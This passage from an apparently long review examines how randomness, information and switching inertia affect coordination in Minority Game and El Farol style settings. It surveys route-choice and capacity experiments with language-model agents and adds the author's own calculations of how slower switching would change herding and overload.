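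The same problem arises with two agents. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) describes a game in which two players each choose one of two actions and win only if their choices differ. If both follow the same policy, see the same things and have no source of randomness, they always make the same choice and lose. If each tosses a coin independently, they win half the time. To do better in a single round, they can each draw a string of random bits and show it to the other, and the one with the higher number takes the first action while the other takes the second. With ten bits each, they would draw the same number once in 1,024 tries on average. But this requires communication, which agents in the Minority Game don't have.

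Language models show the same weakness. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), two copies of the same model tended to settle on the same obvious choice, which helped in games where they had to match but hurt in games where they had to differ. Knowing that they were identical did not help, and could push both towards the same rule of thumb. In Sasidevan and Dhar's co-action equilibrium, this knowledge helps only because agents use it to choose a switching probability, and each then decides at random, independently of the others, whether to move.

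*Theory of Scene* (2026) tested whether randomness in the model's output is enough. In one task, the agents had to choose different targets. At temperature 0, where a language model always picks its most likely next word, they completed no episodes, even when given public roles as leader or follower. A higher temperature separated them on some steps, but not reliably, because agents that sample from the same distribution sometimes pick the same target. The higher temperature also made them worse at tasks where they had to agree. However, occasional collisions matter less in a Minority Game with many players, where a roughly even split is good enough.

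### How much variety is needed?

Wong and colleagues gave their agents' strategies head starts, which also keep agents from herding, but the group takes longer to settle. The table uses Wong and colleagues' formulas for about 1,000 agents with a memory of one round. The last column is the standard deviation of wins minus losses among agents with two identical strategies.

| Points split between each agent's strategies | Diversity | Volatility | Rounds to settle | Spread in wins minus losses |
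|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.24 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 16 | 0.026 | 14 | 7 |
| 262,000 | 256 | 0.005 | 55 | 28 |

The group takes four times as long to settle when its diversity is sixteen times as high. At high diversity, volatility no longer falls in inverse proportion to diversity. When only a few agents switch in each round, the number that switch varies a lot by chance, and the rounds with more switches are the most likely to become part of the final cycle.

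The spread in winnings arises while the group is settling. Some agents happen to hold strategies that do well in that period, and they keep their lead afterwards because both sides then win equally often. A lead of 28 points would matter in a game of 100 rounds but hardly at all in one of 100,000.

These drawbacks are small for a group that settles once. They would be larger if conditions changed often, because the agents would have to adjust each time and their score gaps could be poorly suited to the new conditions.

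### Does a more detailed signal help?

So far, agents have learned only which side won. In *Effect of detailed information in Minority Game*, Sasidevan (2015) let them see exactly how many agents had chosen side A. Each strategy lists a side for every possible count, or for every combination of counts if the agents remember more than one round. The rest of the game is standard.

The best memory length is then two rounds for any sufficiently large group. With that memory, volatility settles at about 0.5, half the coin-toss value. With a memory of one round, agents do better than chance in groups of up to about 400 but worse in larger ones. With three rounds or more, volatility approaches the coin-toss value of 1 as the group grows.

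These results follow from the number of signals that agents actually see. Attendance usually stays within about √N of an even split, so the number of attendance figures that come up regularly is proportional to √N. For 10,000 agents, that is roughly 100 figures and an alpha of about 0.01, and the agents herd. Two rounds give about 100 × 100 = 10,000 combinations and an alpha of about 1. Because the number of combinations grows in proportion to N, alpha stays about the same for any group size. Three rounds give too many combinations for the agents to learn from.

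Agents did even better when Sasidevan showed all of them the same random number between 0 and N instead of the real attendance. Volatility fell to about 0.36 with a memory of one round. All N + 1 numbers come up equally often, which gives the agents many more signals to tell apart than real attendance does. As in Cavagna's experiment, the agents benefit from having enough shared labels, whether or not the labels are informative.

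Sasidevan also tested a very weak form of inertia, in which agents keep their current strategy when scores are tied instead of tossing a coin. When agents had detailed information and a memory of one round, this rule lowered volatility over a wide range of group sizes. With up to about 250 agents, attendance followed a regular cycle with small swings. In Man and Chau's game, the same rule made the harmful 2^(M+1)-round cycle more regular, so the rule's effect depends on the signal.

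More detail can also make things worse. In *Local and global optimization in Parallel Minority Games*, Biswas, Yaramati and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 locations with an average of 101 agents each. Each agent could use only two of the locations. Of the four levels of information they compared, the second worked best. At that level, agents knew the head count at their own location and whether their other location was less crowded, but not by how much. Agents who knew both head counts ended up with more uneven crowds and won less often. Biswas and colleagues attribute this to overcrowding, since agents from many locations may move to the same quiet one at once.

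But the less informed agents were also more cautious. An agent at a location with 121 people would initially guess that its alternative had 110 and move with a probability of 4.5%, which then shrank to zero over time. An agent who knew that the alternative had 81 would move with a probability of 16.5%, and no schedule reduced its willingness. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of less information from that of growing inertia. The cautious agents were also slow. The variance in crowd sizes fell with the cube root of the time allowed, so halving it took eight times as long.

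In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) varied how much information ten copies of a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, received. In one of their six games, a version of the El Farol problem, every agent saw its own past choices and a short summary of the group's last result. The researchers added between 0 and 90 links, each of which let one agent see another's past choices. With 90 links, every agent could see all the others' past choices.

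The group tended to do worse as the number of links grew, although not at every step. Agents did the opposite of what they saw others choose, and with more links they reacted more in unison, so too many went in some rounds and too few in others. The model ran at a temperature of 0.7, which gave the agents some private randomness, but not enough to prevent these swings. With the number of links fixed at 40, the worst arrangement was two tightly linked halves with only a narrow connection between them, and a well-mixed network was safer.

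## What do AI agents do with a shared report, and would inertia help them?

Language-model agents herd in two ways, and inertia would probably prevent only one of them. If agents switch to the road that was emptier yesterday, they oscillate between roads, and slower switching should reduce the oscillation. If they all avoid that road because they expect the others to take it, they concentrate on the busy road, and slower switching doesn't move them off it. Ezaki and colleagues produced both kinds of herding in agents that shared a model by changing only a daily message.

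### Four traffic reports

The main version of the two-road experiment lasted 60 days. Each of the 50 agents was a separate call to the model GPT-5.4-mini, with its reasoning mode off. A road takes about 20 minutes when it is nearly empty, 60 when the drivers split evenly, and 100 when all of them use it. Each agent's prompt included these rules, the agent's own routes and travel times for the last five days, a line about how much the agent dislikes delays, and a request to think about how the other drivers might react to the same information.

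The researchers compared four versions of the daily traffic report:

- **None:** agents knew only their own travel times.
- **Numbers:** yesterday's travel time on each road.
- **Tip:** the name of the road that was less crowded yesterday.
- **Tip and warning:** the same tip, with a sentence saying that many drivers would probably see it and switch, so the road might become congested.

Each version ran ten times. In the table, imbalance is the average distance between a road's share of drivers and one half, so it is 0 for an even split and 0.5 if everyone is on one road. The figures cover day 6 onwards and are medians of the ten runs, except in the fourth column, which gives means.

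| Report | Imbalance | Agents switching each day | Agents choosing yesterday's emptier road | Travel time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 99% | 96% | 96.4 |
| Numbers | 0.23 | 66% | 69% | 71.5 |
| Tip | 0.13 | 71% | 54% | 64.4 |
| Tip and warning | 0.47 | 7% | 4% | 94.8 |

Almost all the agents changed roads every morning when they had no report. With the warning, hardly any did, and about 96% of them used the same road. The two groups lost nearly the same amount of time, so a low switching rate doesn't mean that agents are sharing the roads well.

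The warned agents could easily have done better. When the split is 47:3, a driver on the busy road takes 95 minutes and could cut this to 26 by being the only one to switch. Few did, and all ten groups were still stuck when the researchers extended the runs to day 100.

The warned agents seem to have made the same choice afresh every day because the message kept giving them the same reason, although the resulting behaviour looks like extreme inertia. In groups of 20, they switched after only 3% of their slow days but after every fast day. An agent with inertia would also have stayed on the quiet road after a fast day there. In one run, 89% of the warned agents' explanations mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road, although such explanations may not reflect how the model reached its choice.

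The agents also responded at once when the message changed. In the five runs where a first report of travel times sent nearly everyone to the emptier road, the agents had received warnings for the previous 30 days. In the opposite test, five groups that had been receiving travel times got the warning instead. On the first day of the warning, no agent took the road that had been emptier, and average travel times rose to between 91 and 96 minutes over days 36 to 50.

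Standard learning models would not have predicted these results. Ezaki and colleagues also simulated agents that keep a running estimate of each road's travel time and usually choose the road with the lower estimate. Giving these agents numbers raised their travel time from 61 to 91 minutes, because they all corrected their estimates in the same direction. Giving the GPT agents numbers lowered theirs from 96 to 71 minutes.

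### What slower switching would do

The following calculation is not from Ezaki and colleagues, but it uses their measurements to estimate what inertia would do. Suppose each agent reconsiders its route with probability q each day and otherwise stays where it is. When it reconsiders, it picks yesterday's emptier road with probability f. If the busier road has a share of ½ + x of the agents today, its share tomorrow will be

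½ + (1 − q)x − q(f − ½)

If f is above ½, the last term pulls agents off the busier road. The imbalance shrinks until the crowd crosses over, and from then on the roads swap roles every day. The swing settles at the size for which tomorrow's imbalance is the exact reverse of today's:

x = q(f − ½)/(2 − q)

At f = 1, this agrees with the formula for random switching by Reents and colleagues.

If f is below ½, the last term adds agents to the busier road, and that road stays the busier one. Its share settles at 1 − f regardless of q. With a low q, few agents move to the quieter road on any given day, but few leave it either, so the split ends up the same.

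The table applies this to the values of f that Ezaki and colleagues measured. At q = 0.2, an agent reconsiders every five days on average.

| Report | f | Imbalance at q = 1 | Travel time (minutes) at q = 1 | Imbalance at q = 0.2 | Travel time (minutes) at q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.46 | 93.9 | 0.05 | 60.4 |
| Numbers | 0.69 | 0.19 | 65.8 | 0.02 | 60.1 |
| Tip | 0.54 | 0.04 | 60.3 | 0.00 | 60.0 |
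| Tip and warning | 0.04 | 0.46 | 93.9 | 0.46 | 93.9 |

Inertia removes almost all the delay caused by oscillation. It also postpones concentration, but doesn't reduce the delay that concentration causes. If warned agents start evenly split, the busy road's share passes 90% after one day at q = 1 and after about ten days at q = 0.2.

However, inertia could make it safer to correct a bad message. When Ezaki and colleagues replaced the warning with numbers, so many agents moved at once that the average travel time on the first day was still 94 to 100 minutes. If only a fifth of the agents had reconsidered that day, about 77% would have been on the old road and the average would have been about 72 minutes.

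The calculation assumes, among other things, that agents reconsider at independent times, not all on the same day, and that the group is large. Among 50 agents, chance variation would add roughly 0.4 minutes to the 60.4 in the first row, making the result about as good as coin tossing.

The calculation also treats f as constant from day to day. This is a good approximation for agents with no report or with the warning, but not for those with the tip. On average, 54% of them followed the tip, but the share varied a lot. This variation caused about 4 of their 4.4 minutes of delay beyond the ideal 60. If the share varies independently from day to day, setting q to 0.2 would cut that part of the delay to about a ninth of its size.

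Agents without a report did not simply pick the emptier road either. In one run, about four agents were on the quieter road each day, yet 99.6% of all agents switched daily. Those four must therefore have been switching too, even though they were always on the quieter road and had a fast trip. If agents swap roads whenever they reconsider, whichever road they are on, each day multiplies the imbalance by 1 − 2q. At q = 0.2, the imbalance shrinks by 40% a day, so inertia would end the oscillation in this case too.

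The least certain assumption is that f would stay the same once agents had inertia. With smaller swings, the two roads' travel times would be closer, and agents might respond less strongly to the difference. An agent that stayed on one road for five days would also have a different history in its prompt, and the effect of that on the model's choices is hard to predict.

### Other wordings, models and reasoning settings

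The warning's effect varied with its wording. One paraphrase had the same effect as the original, while another gave 83 minutes, with about a quarter of the agents switching each day. A more strongly worded warning put nearly all the agents on one road. Showing agents their full history instead of the last five days didn't help. Groups of 20 agents with the full history averaged 97 minutes with the warning.

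Adding numbers to the warning cut travel time from 95 to 86 minutes and raised the share of agents choosing the emptier road from 4% to 13%. But adding numbers to the tip increased travel time from 64 to 80 minutes. With both the tip and the numbers, 82% of the agents chose the emptier road, and all five groups oscillated. By the formula above, q = 0.2 would reduce these groups' imbalance from about 0.32 to 0.04.

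Ezaki and colleagues repeated the tip and warning experiments with other models and with reasoning turned on. The table gives the means of five runs with 50 agents each.

| Model | Choosing the emptier road, tip | Travel time, tip | Choosing the emptier road, warning | Travel time, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 85.3 | 13% | 88.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 24% | 78.1 | 13% | 83.3 |
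| GPT-5.4-mini, low reasoning | 69% | 66.9 | 26% | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, medium reasoning | 58% | 62.3 | 21% | 74.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 35% | 67.8 | 19% | 78.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning | 5% | 92.4 | 7% | 89.5 |

Every model leaned away from the emptier road when warned, so by the calculation above, inertia alone would not bring any of these groups to an even split. Claude, Gemini and GPT-6 Luna leaned away from it even with the bare tip. But by the researchers' criteria for imbalance and switching, only GPT-6 Luna with medium reasoning became stuck on one road as completely as the original GPT agents. Medium reasoning is this newer model's default, and with it the agents got stuck in all ten runs, with or without the warning. Reasoning made GPT-5.4-mini agents less likely to concentrate on one road, so the effect of reasoning depends on the model.

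Inertia could still help some of these groups a little. Claude agents with the tip lost about 25 minutes compared with an even split. About 9 of those minutes came from their average preference for one road, and the rest came from day-to-day changes in that preference, which slower switching might smooth out.

The same models behaved differently with other reports. In two runs each, Claude and Gemini agents averaged 73 minutes without a report and 83 minutes with numbers. About 92% of them switched each day when given numbers. Numbers made these agents oscillate more, although they had reduced oscillation among the GPT agents. An operator who tests a report on one model therefore can't assume it will work for another.

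### Warning only some of the agents

Reducing concentration requires changing which road the agents prefer, and giving them different information can do this. In a group of 20 agents, Ezaki and colleagues sent the tip and warning to some and numbers to the rest.

| Warned agents out of 20 | Imbalance | Travel time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 71 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 65 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 69 |
| 15 | 0.35 | 80 |
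| 20 | 0.47 | 95 |

Agents given numbers over-react, and about 70% of them take the emptier road. Nearly all the agents given the warning avoid that road, which makes them an anticrowd in Minority Game terms. If both groups kept behaving this way, warning 30% of the agents would split traffic evenly between the roads on average. In groups of 50, travel time was lowest, at about 63.5 minutes, when 12 agents received the warning.

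Mixing messages worked slightly less well than this reasoning predicts. With 5 of 20 agents warned, the expected imbalance is 0.03, or 0.09 after allowing for chance, but the measured imbalance was 0.14. The right proportion also depends on how strongly each message affects the model in use. In one run, the researchers warned 38 of 50 agents halfway through, which was too many, and travel time rose from 71 to 79 minutes.

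### People on the same roads

People did not herd in this game. Ezaki and colleagues recruited 240 people to play it for 40 days in groups of 20. Half the groups saw numbers and half saw the tip and warning. Trips averaged about 62 minutes in both conditions, the same as if everyone had chosen by tossing a coin. GPT groups of the same size averaged 73 minutes with numbers and 96 with the warning. The comparison isn't exact, because people earned more money for shorter trips and were not asked to anticipate what others would do.

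Inertia does not explain this result for people, since about 44% of them changed roads each day. Those with numbers switched after 45% of their slow days and 39% of their fast ones, so they reacted only weakly to their own travel times. GPT agents with numbers switched after 77% of their slow days and 46% of their fast ones.

People varied more than the agents did. Some nearly always took the road that had been emptier, others nearly always avoided it, and most kept the same tendency throughout. The standard deviation of this tendency across people was about 0.26, compared with the 0.09 expected by chance if everyone had the same tendency. Among GPT agents with numbers it was 0.09, barely more than chance. Ezaki and colleagues suggest that this variety may have kept the human groups balanced, but they did not test its effect separately.

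They then put people and GPT agents together, with a further 240 people in 24 groups of 20. Everyone received the tip and warning.

| Agents in the group | Average travel time (minutes) | People's travel time | Agents' travel time | People choosing the emptier road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 65% |
| 10 | 61.9 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 83% |
| 15 | 71.0 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 91% |

As the number of agents grew, people more often took the road that the agents avoided. In groups with 15 agents, the share of people who did so rose from 62% in the first days to 95% in the last ten days. People did not need to know how many agents there were. In groups with 5 agents, they guessed on average that 63% of the players were AI, but 25% were.

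With ten agents, the group as a whole did about as well as an all-human one, although the agents spent over nine minutes a day longer on the road than the people did. With 15 agents, the five people could no longer balance the traffic across the roads, and the agents' trips took nearly twice as long as the people's. If real commuters let such agents choose their road, they would have these longer trips, and inertia would not shorten them as long as the agents preferred the busy road.

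### Groups that settled near equilibrium

Earlier studies of language models and route choice often report that agents end up close to an equilibrium, but the split between routes can average close to equilibrium while swinging widely from day to day. In *AI-Driven Day-to-Day Route Choice* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2024), 16 agents chose between two routes for 100 days. A route took 6 minutes plus 2 for every driver on it, so each route took 22 minutes when the agents split evenly. The agents knew the previous day's times, a smoothed average for each route, and their own personality profile. The models ran at temperature 0, so the agents had almost no private randomness.

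The table shows travel times on the first route, next to those of people in an earlier laboratory experiment. An extra driver adds 2 minutes to the travel time and 2 to the difference between the routes, so the volatility is the variance of the travel time divided by 16.

| Drivers | Mean (minutes) | Standard deviation | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 22.1 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 22.3 | 13.2 | 10.9 |
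| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 24.0 | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.7 | 4.7 | 1.4 |
| Yi Medium | 26.7 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |

GPT-4o came closest of all the models to the ideal average, but its agents were by far the most volatile. They tended to choose the same route on the same day and moved back and forth in cycles, even though their prompts gave them different personalities. The Yi agents were mildly concentrated, with an average of about 10 of the 16 on the first route.

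Wang and colleagues also estimated how an agent's chance of switching depends on the difference in travel time. When travel times were equal, people switched about 32% of the time, and GPT-4o agents 27% or 41%, depending on their route. Both were more likely to stay than to switch, although the estimates for GPT-4o are too imprecise to rule out an even chance. But GPT-4o agents reacted about three times as strongly as people to each extra minute of difference.

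These estimates allow another rough calculation, which is not in the paper. Among people, a small imbalance should reverse the next day and shrink to about a tenth of its size. Among GPT-4o agents, it should reverse and grow by about 9%, so the swings get larger each day. If each GPT-4o agent reconsidered only every other day on average, at independent times, the imbalance would shrink to about a twentieth of its size by the next day. A slight preference for staying is not enough when agents react this strongly to differences, but moderate added inertia might be.

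How the prompt presents the past also affects the swings. In Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, 18 GPT-4o agents chose between two equally good routes for 40 rounds. The researchers varied three things, which gave eight versions of the prompt:

- Agents saw either the full transcript of the game so far, including their own earlier answers, or a short summary of every round.
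- They learned either their payoff or their regret, meaning how much more they would have earned on the best route.
- They saw either everyone's choices or only their own.

Giving agents the full transcript made the biggest difference. They crowded onto the same route, leaving an average of only about 15% on the quieter one. With a summary, the quieter route had about 40%. Coin tossing would give 41%, so agents with summaries spread out about as evenly as chance would, with fewer switches.

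Goodyear and colleagues noticed that agents with the full transcript often reasoned only from the last round. A summary may have helped by leading agents to weigh the whole history, much as a low learning rate does. This explanation is based on some of the agents' answers and was not tested separately. Agents also switched less when they saw only their own choices, which fits Ilami and Heydari's finding that agents tended to do worse when they saw more of each other's choices.

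In a second network, stable behaviour was inefficient. This network had a third route that was always at least as good for the individual driver as the other two, but if all 18 drivers took it, each paid 360 instead of 300. An average of 4.7 to 17.7 agents took this route, depending on the prompt. Agents shown summaries, regrets and only their own choices settled on it most firmly. A prompt that reduces switching can therefore keep agents in an outcome that is worse for all of them.

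### Experiments that slow the agents down

Two studies deliberately made language-model agents, or the rule that adjusts their choices, slower to change. In *LLM-ABM for Transportation*, Liu, Yang and Yin (2025) wrote inertia into the prompt. Their 40 agents chose between two routes for 20 days. The first route took 20 minutes plus 3 minutes for each driver on it, and the second took 40 minutes plus 1 minute for each driver on it.

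On the first day, all the agents chose the first route because it was faster when empty, and the trip took 140 minutes. Some then moved to the second route. After six days of adjustment, 15 agents were on the first route and 25 on the second, and both routes took 65 minutes. The agents then stayed where they were. Switching would have lengthened the trip to 66 minutes for an agent on the first route and to 68 minutes for one on the second.

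The route experiment had no comparison group without inertia, so it can't show that inertia was the cause. Liu and colleagues made that comparison in a second experiment, in which 40 agents chose when to leave for work through a bottleneck. The prompt discouraged agents from changing their departure time much unless they had to. Over 40 days, late arrivals fell from more than 40% to 16%. When the researchers removed the inertia, agents over-reacted to delays, and the group took longer to settle or did not settle at all. They give no figures for this comparison, but it is the most direct evidence that inertia helps language-model agents.

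They also reminded agents in the prompt that others were adjusting at the same time. Without this reminder, agents left earlier and earlier to avoid the traffic. Ezaki and colleagues gave all their agents a similar instruction, and suspect it may have encouraged the agents to act on what they expected others to do. Thinking about other drivers may therefore help in one setting and hurt in another.

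Liu and colleagues' prompt described inertia vaguely, which may also have affected the results. They report that agents sometimes kept their plans even after noticing congestion, and that this helped agents with identical settings make different choices. If so, the prompt added private randomness as well as slowness to switch, and the study can't separate their effects.

Sun and Li (2025), in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling*, used a fixed rule to set the size of each change instead of leaving it to the model. In their simulation, one language model represents a group of similar travellers and keeps a probability for each route. Every day it reads about the travel times and names the routes to use more. The rule then moves part of the probability from the other routes to those. With a step of 0.1, for example, a 60:40 split becomes 54:46 if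 the model names the second route. The step shrinks as the days pass.

With this rule, traffic settled close to equilibrium on all three road networks that Sun and Li tried. It remained unstable in two comparison versions where the model set the new probabilities itself. In one of these, the model first named the routes it wanted to use more, as under the fixed rule, and then decided how far to shift. These results suggest that the model could tell which way to adjust but not by how much, and that a small enough step makes up for this.

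If the model always picks the emptier of two routes, Sun and Li's rule is the same as the calculation above with f = 1 and q equal to the step. A constant step of 0.1 would leave an imbalance of about 0.03, and a shrinking step removes it. But if the model picked the busier route, as most of Ezaki and colleagues' warned agents would, the rule would slowly move everyone onto that route.

The simulation also makes it easier for traffic to settle than it would be with separate agents, because the traffic on each route always matches the model's probabilities exactly, without chance variation. A shrinking step also makes the daily changes fade whether or not traffic is near equilibrium, so how close traffic came to equilibrium is better evidence than the fading. The shrinking step slows later responses too. If the step on day t is 1/t and a route becomes much worse on day 100, its traffic will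 take another 100 days to halve.

No published experiment seems to have given separate language-model agents a measured amount of inertia and compared how much they herd at different levels. The two-road game would make this easy to test. Before each decision, a program outside the model would randomly decide whether the agent may reconsider or must keep its road. If f stays the same, letting one agent in five reconsider each day should bring the groups without a report from 96 minutes to about 61 and leave the warned groups at about 95.

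## What happens when agents compete for a service with limited capacity?

An even split is best on two identical roads, but the fixed capacity of a server, a wireless channel or a row of car chargers may be far from half the number of agents. Suppose 1,000 agents read that a server has room for 100 more requests. If they all send one, 900 fail. If the error message gives all 900 the same ten-second retry delay, their requests collide again. Similarly, a cheap charging hour can attract more electric cars than the chargers can serve.

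A service can be overloaded because demand swings too widely around an acceptable average or because the average itself is too high. Switching inertia can reduce the swings, but it doesn't lower the average.

### Seven small language models

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) simulates seven devices that share a resource with a capacity of 1 to 6. In each round, every device either requests access or holds back. If the requests fit within the capacity, each device that made one gains a point and the others lose one. If there are too many requests, the devices that made them each lose a point and the others gain one.

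The devices run six small language models with 124 to 410 million parameters, one of them twice. Each model reads how many devices requested access in the last ten rounds, as a string such as "3,1,2,4,", and gives a probability for every possible next number. Code outside the model adds up the probabilities of the numbers within capacity. If this total is L, the device requests access with probability

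pL + (1 − p)(1 − L)

Here p is the device's disposition. At p = 1 the device follows its model's forecast, and at p = 0 it does the opposite. If the model forecasts a 20% chance of enough room, a device with p = 1 requests access 20% of the time and a device with p = 0 requests it 80% of the time.

Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

- **Level 1:** independent coin flips, in which each device requests access with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of devices.
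- **Level 2:** identical models whose dispositions adapt to their results.
- **Level 3:** different models that all follow their forecasts.
- **Level 4:** different models whose dispositions adapt.
- **Level 5:** the same as level 4, with a rule that sorts devices into groups with similar dispositions.

He ran the last three levels 20 times each, for 500 rounds, at every capacity. The results for the first two are calculations.

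When capacity was below about half the number of devices, the coin flips overloaded the system least often. The identical learners overloaded it most often, because all seven can herd together. When capacity was 4 or more, levels 4 and 5 did best, with almost no overload at capacities of 5 and 6. In groups of 11 and 15, the ranking also changed when capacity was near half the group size.

The coin flips have an important advantage because Johnson set their probability using the capacity and the number of devices, neither of which the devices know. The outside code applies the capacity to the models' forecasts, but nothing makes total demand match it. The table, which is not from the paper, shows how much the coins' probability matters by comparing the chance of overload when seven devices flip coins at Johnson's setting with the chance when they flip fair coins and ignore the capacity.

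| Capacity | Coins set to the capacity | Fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The order changes between 3 and 4 here too, although no device in either column learns or forecasts. At a capacity of 1, Johnson measured overload in 91.5% of rounds at level 5, close to the 94% for fair coins.

The starting dispositions probably explain the resemblance. At levels 4 and 5 they are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, so if the models make similar forecasts, the followers and their opposites balance out and average demand is 3.5 whatever the capacity. Johnson reports that demand at level 5 stayed around 3 or 4 even when there was room for more. Much of the change in order may therefore come from this average rather than from the devices' sophistication. Low overload at high capacity also comes with unused places,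 which the overload rate doesn't measure. With a capacity of 6, two or three places stay empty in a typical round.

For a city with seven electric cars, Johnson recommends identical cheap software in every car if there are two charging stations, and diverse learning models if there are five. According to the table, the cheap software would overload two stations in 32% of rounds. It would also need the number of cars and stations, and each car would need a private source of randomness.

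With 15 devices, the grouping rule at level 5 lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points when capacity was 40% of the group, but raised it by 8.9 points when capacity was 67%. Johnson attributes the improvement to smaller swings. Seven devices usually formed two opposing groups of three, with one device acting alone, which he says limits the variance to 3² + 3² + 1² = 19, compared with 7² = 49 if all seven move together.

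If average demand is above capacity, smaller swings cause more overload because demand dips below the limit less often. If average demand is near half the group, larger swings would make it drop below a low capacity more often and exceed a high one more often, which would explain both effects. Johnson's own figure of 19 is well above the 7 that independent fair coin flips give on the same scale.

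Devices earned points for staying away when the service was too busy, so some scored very well while the system was failing. At a capacity of 1, followers at level 5 won 84% of rounds, even though the system was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds. At least nine in ten of those wins must therefore have come from staying away rather than using the service.

### Three or four larger models

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson tested larger models in a similar game. They ran the game 43 times, for 30 to 100 rounds each, with three or four agents and a capacity of 1 or 2. The prompts included the number of agents, the capacity, and recent attendance. Many agents also received a personality, such as cautious or optimistic.

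With four agents and a capacity of 2, the larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds. The smaller ones (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) did so in 53.8%. If each agent had requested access with probability 1/2, so that average demand equaled capacity, they would have overloaded it in 31.25% of rounds.

These results don't establish that larger models are worse, because the runs also differed in group size, capacity, personalities and the method of adding randomness, and Mori and Johnson give no margins of error for the two rates. Personality alone made a large difference. With three larger-model agents and a capacity of 1, the overload rates were as follows.

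| Agents | Overload |
|---|---|
| All cautious | 25% |
| Coins set to the capacity | 25.9% |
| Fair coins | 50% |
| All contrarian | 70% |
| All trend-following | 81% |
| All optimistic | 89% |

The 72.5% overload rate is hard to reconcile with another result in the paper. Mori and Johnson sorted their 154 agents into three types by behaviour, and 19 of the 20 agents in the larger-model experiments with four agents fell into one type. On average, agents of this type requested access during an overload in only 21% of all rounds. If 72.5% of rounds were overloaded, and at least three of the four agents requested access in each of them, the average for those runs should be at least 54%.

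Even if the rates are right, coin flips weighted to match the capacity are a demanding standard, because the scoring rewards agents for requesting access more often than that. Suppose three agents flip fair coins for a service with a capacity of 2. The fourth agent wins half the time if it requests access, but only one time in eight if it holds back, because it then wins only when all three others request access. It therefore does better by always requesting access. If all four choose independently with the same probability, that probability must be about 0.65 for none of them to gain by changing it, and the service is then overloaded 57% of the time. The smaller models' overload rate of 53.8% is close to this, so they may have been responding sensibly to a bad incentive, but the larger models' rate is well above it.

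In Mori and Johnson's example of three agents and a capacity of 1, the most agents win when each requests the service with probability 1/2, but this overloads the system in 50% of rounds. A probability of 1/3 overloads it in 25.9%. An operator who wants to prevent overload therefore needs to change the rewards as well as the agents.

### What this implies for inertia

None of these experiments varies switching inertia. Johnson's level 5 contains something like it, because a device leaves its group only when its loyalty to the group falls below a threshold. But level 4 has neither groups nor a threshold, so comparing the two levels doesn't isolate the threshold's effect.

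The overload rates suggest where inertia could help. If the larger models overloaded a capacity of 2 in 72.5% of rounds, they made at least about 2.2 requests per round on average, since each overloaded round had three or more. Their average demand therefore exceeded capacity, which is the form concentration takes when a service has limited capacity.

Inertia reduces swings in demand, which helps prevent overload when average demand is below capacity but could make overload more frequent when average demand is above it. If seven devices each flip a fair coin to decide whether to use the service, average demand is 3.5, and they overload a capacity of 2 in 77% of rounds. A steady demand of 3 or 4 would overload it in every round. At a capacity of 5, steady demand would reduce overload from 6% of rounds to zero.

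In large groups, it could then help a great deal. Mori and Johnson show that if N agents each request access with probability p, and any two agents' choices have a correlation of ρ, the variance of total demand is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

If 1,000 agents each request a service with probability 0.45 in each round, and the service can handle 500 requests per round, a tenth of its capacity is unused on average. If the agents choose independently, overload occurs in about one round in 1,500. A correlation of 0.01 between the agents' requests makes the variance of demand 11 times as large, and overload then occurs in about one round in six if demand roughly follows a normal distribution. A shared status message could easily create a correlation of this size. Inertia could reduce the correlation if it made the agents react to the message at different times.

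The frequency of overload can also be misleading in a large group. If 1,000 agents each flip a fair coin to decide whether to send a request, demand exceeds 500 in nearly half of all rounds, but typically by only about 13 requests. The excess hardly matters if the server can queue a few extra requests, but if the system fails completely at the 501st request, the agents have to aim for an average demand below 500.

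Inertia could also make access less fair, because agents that rarely request service and are slow to change their habits could go without it for longer. About a quarter of Mori and Johnson's agents requested access in only 20% of rounds, and their longest wait between successes averaged 73.5 rounds. An operator who watched only for overload would not notice these agents, so the operator should also check how long each agent waits.

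In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put 20 GPT-4o agents on a grid with a bar that became uncomfortable once 12 were inside. In ten runs, attendance tended to settle slightly above 12. The agents could talk to their neighbours, but only those inside learned whether the bar was crowded, so they had no signal common to all 20. They could move only one square per step, which kept them from all leaving at once. Agents who had been inside longer were more likely to stay when it became crowded. This resembles switching inertia, but the experiment doesn't show whether it kept attendance steady.

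### Random waits before trying again

Engineers have long used random delays to keep machines from acting at the same time. In early Ethernet networks, many computers shared one cable, and if two sent a message at the same time, neither message got through. If both had tried again after the same fixed wait, they would have collided again, so each computer waited a random number of time slots before resending. It drew 0 or 1 after the first collision, a number from 0 to 3 after the second and from 0 to 7 after the third, and the range kept doubling until it reached 0 to 1,023. On the original 10-megabit network, a slot lasted 51.2 millionths of a second, so the longest wait was about a twentieth of a second.

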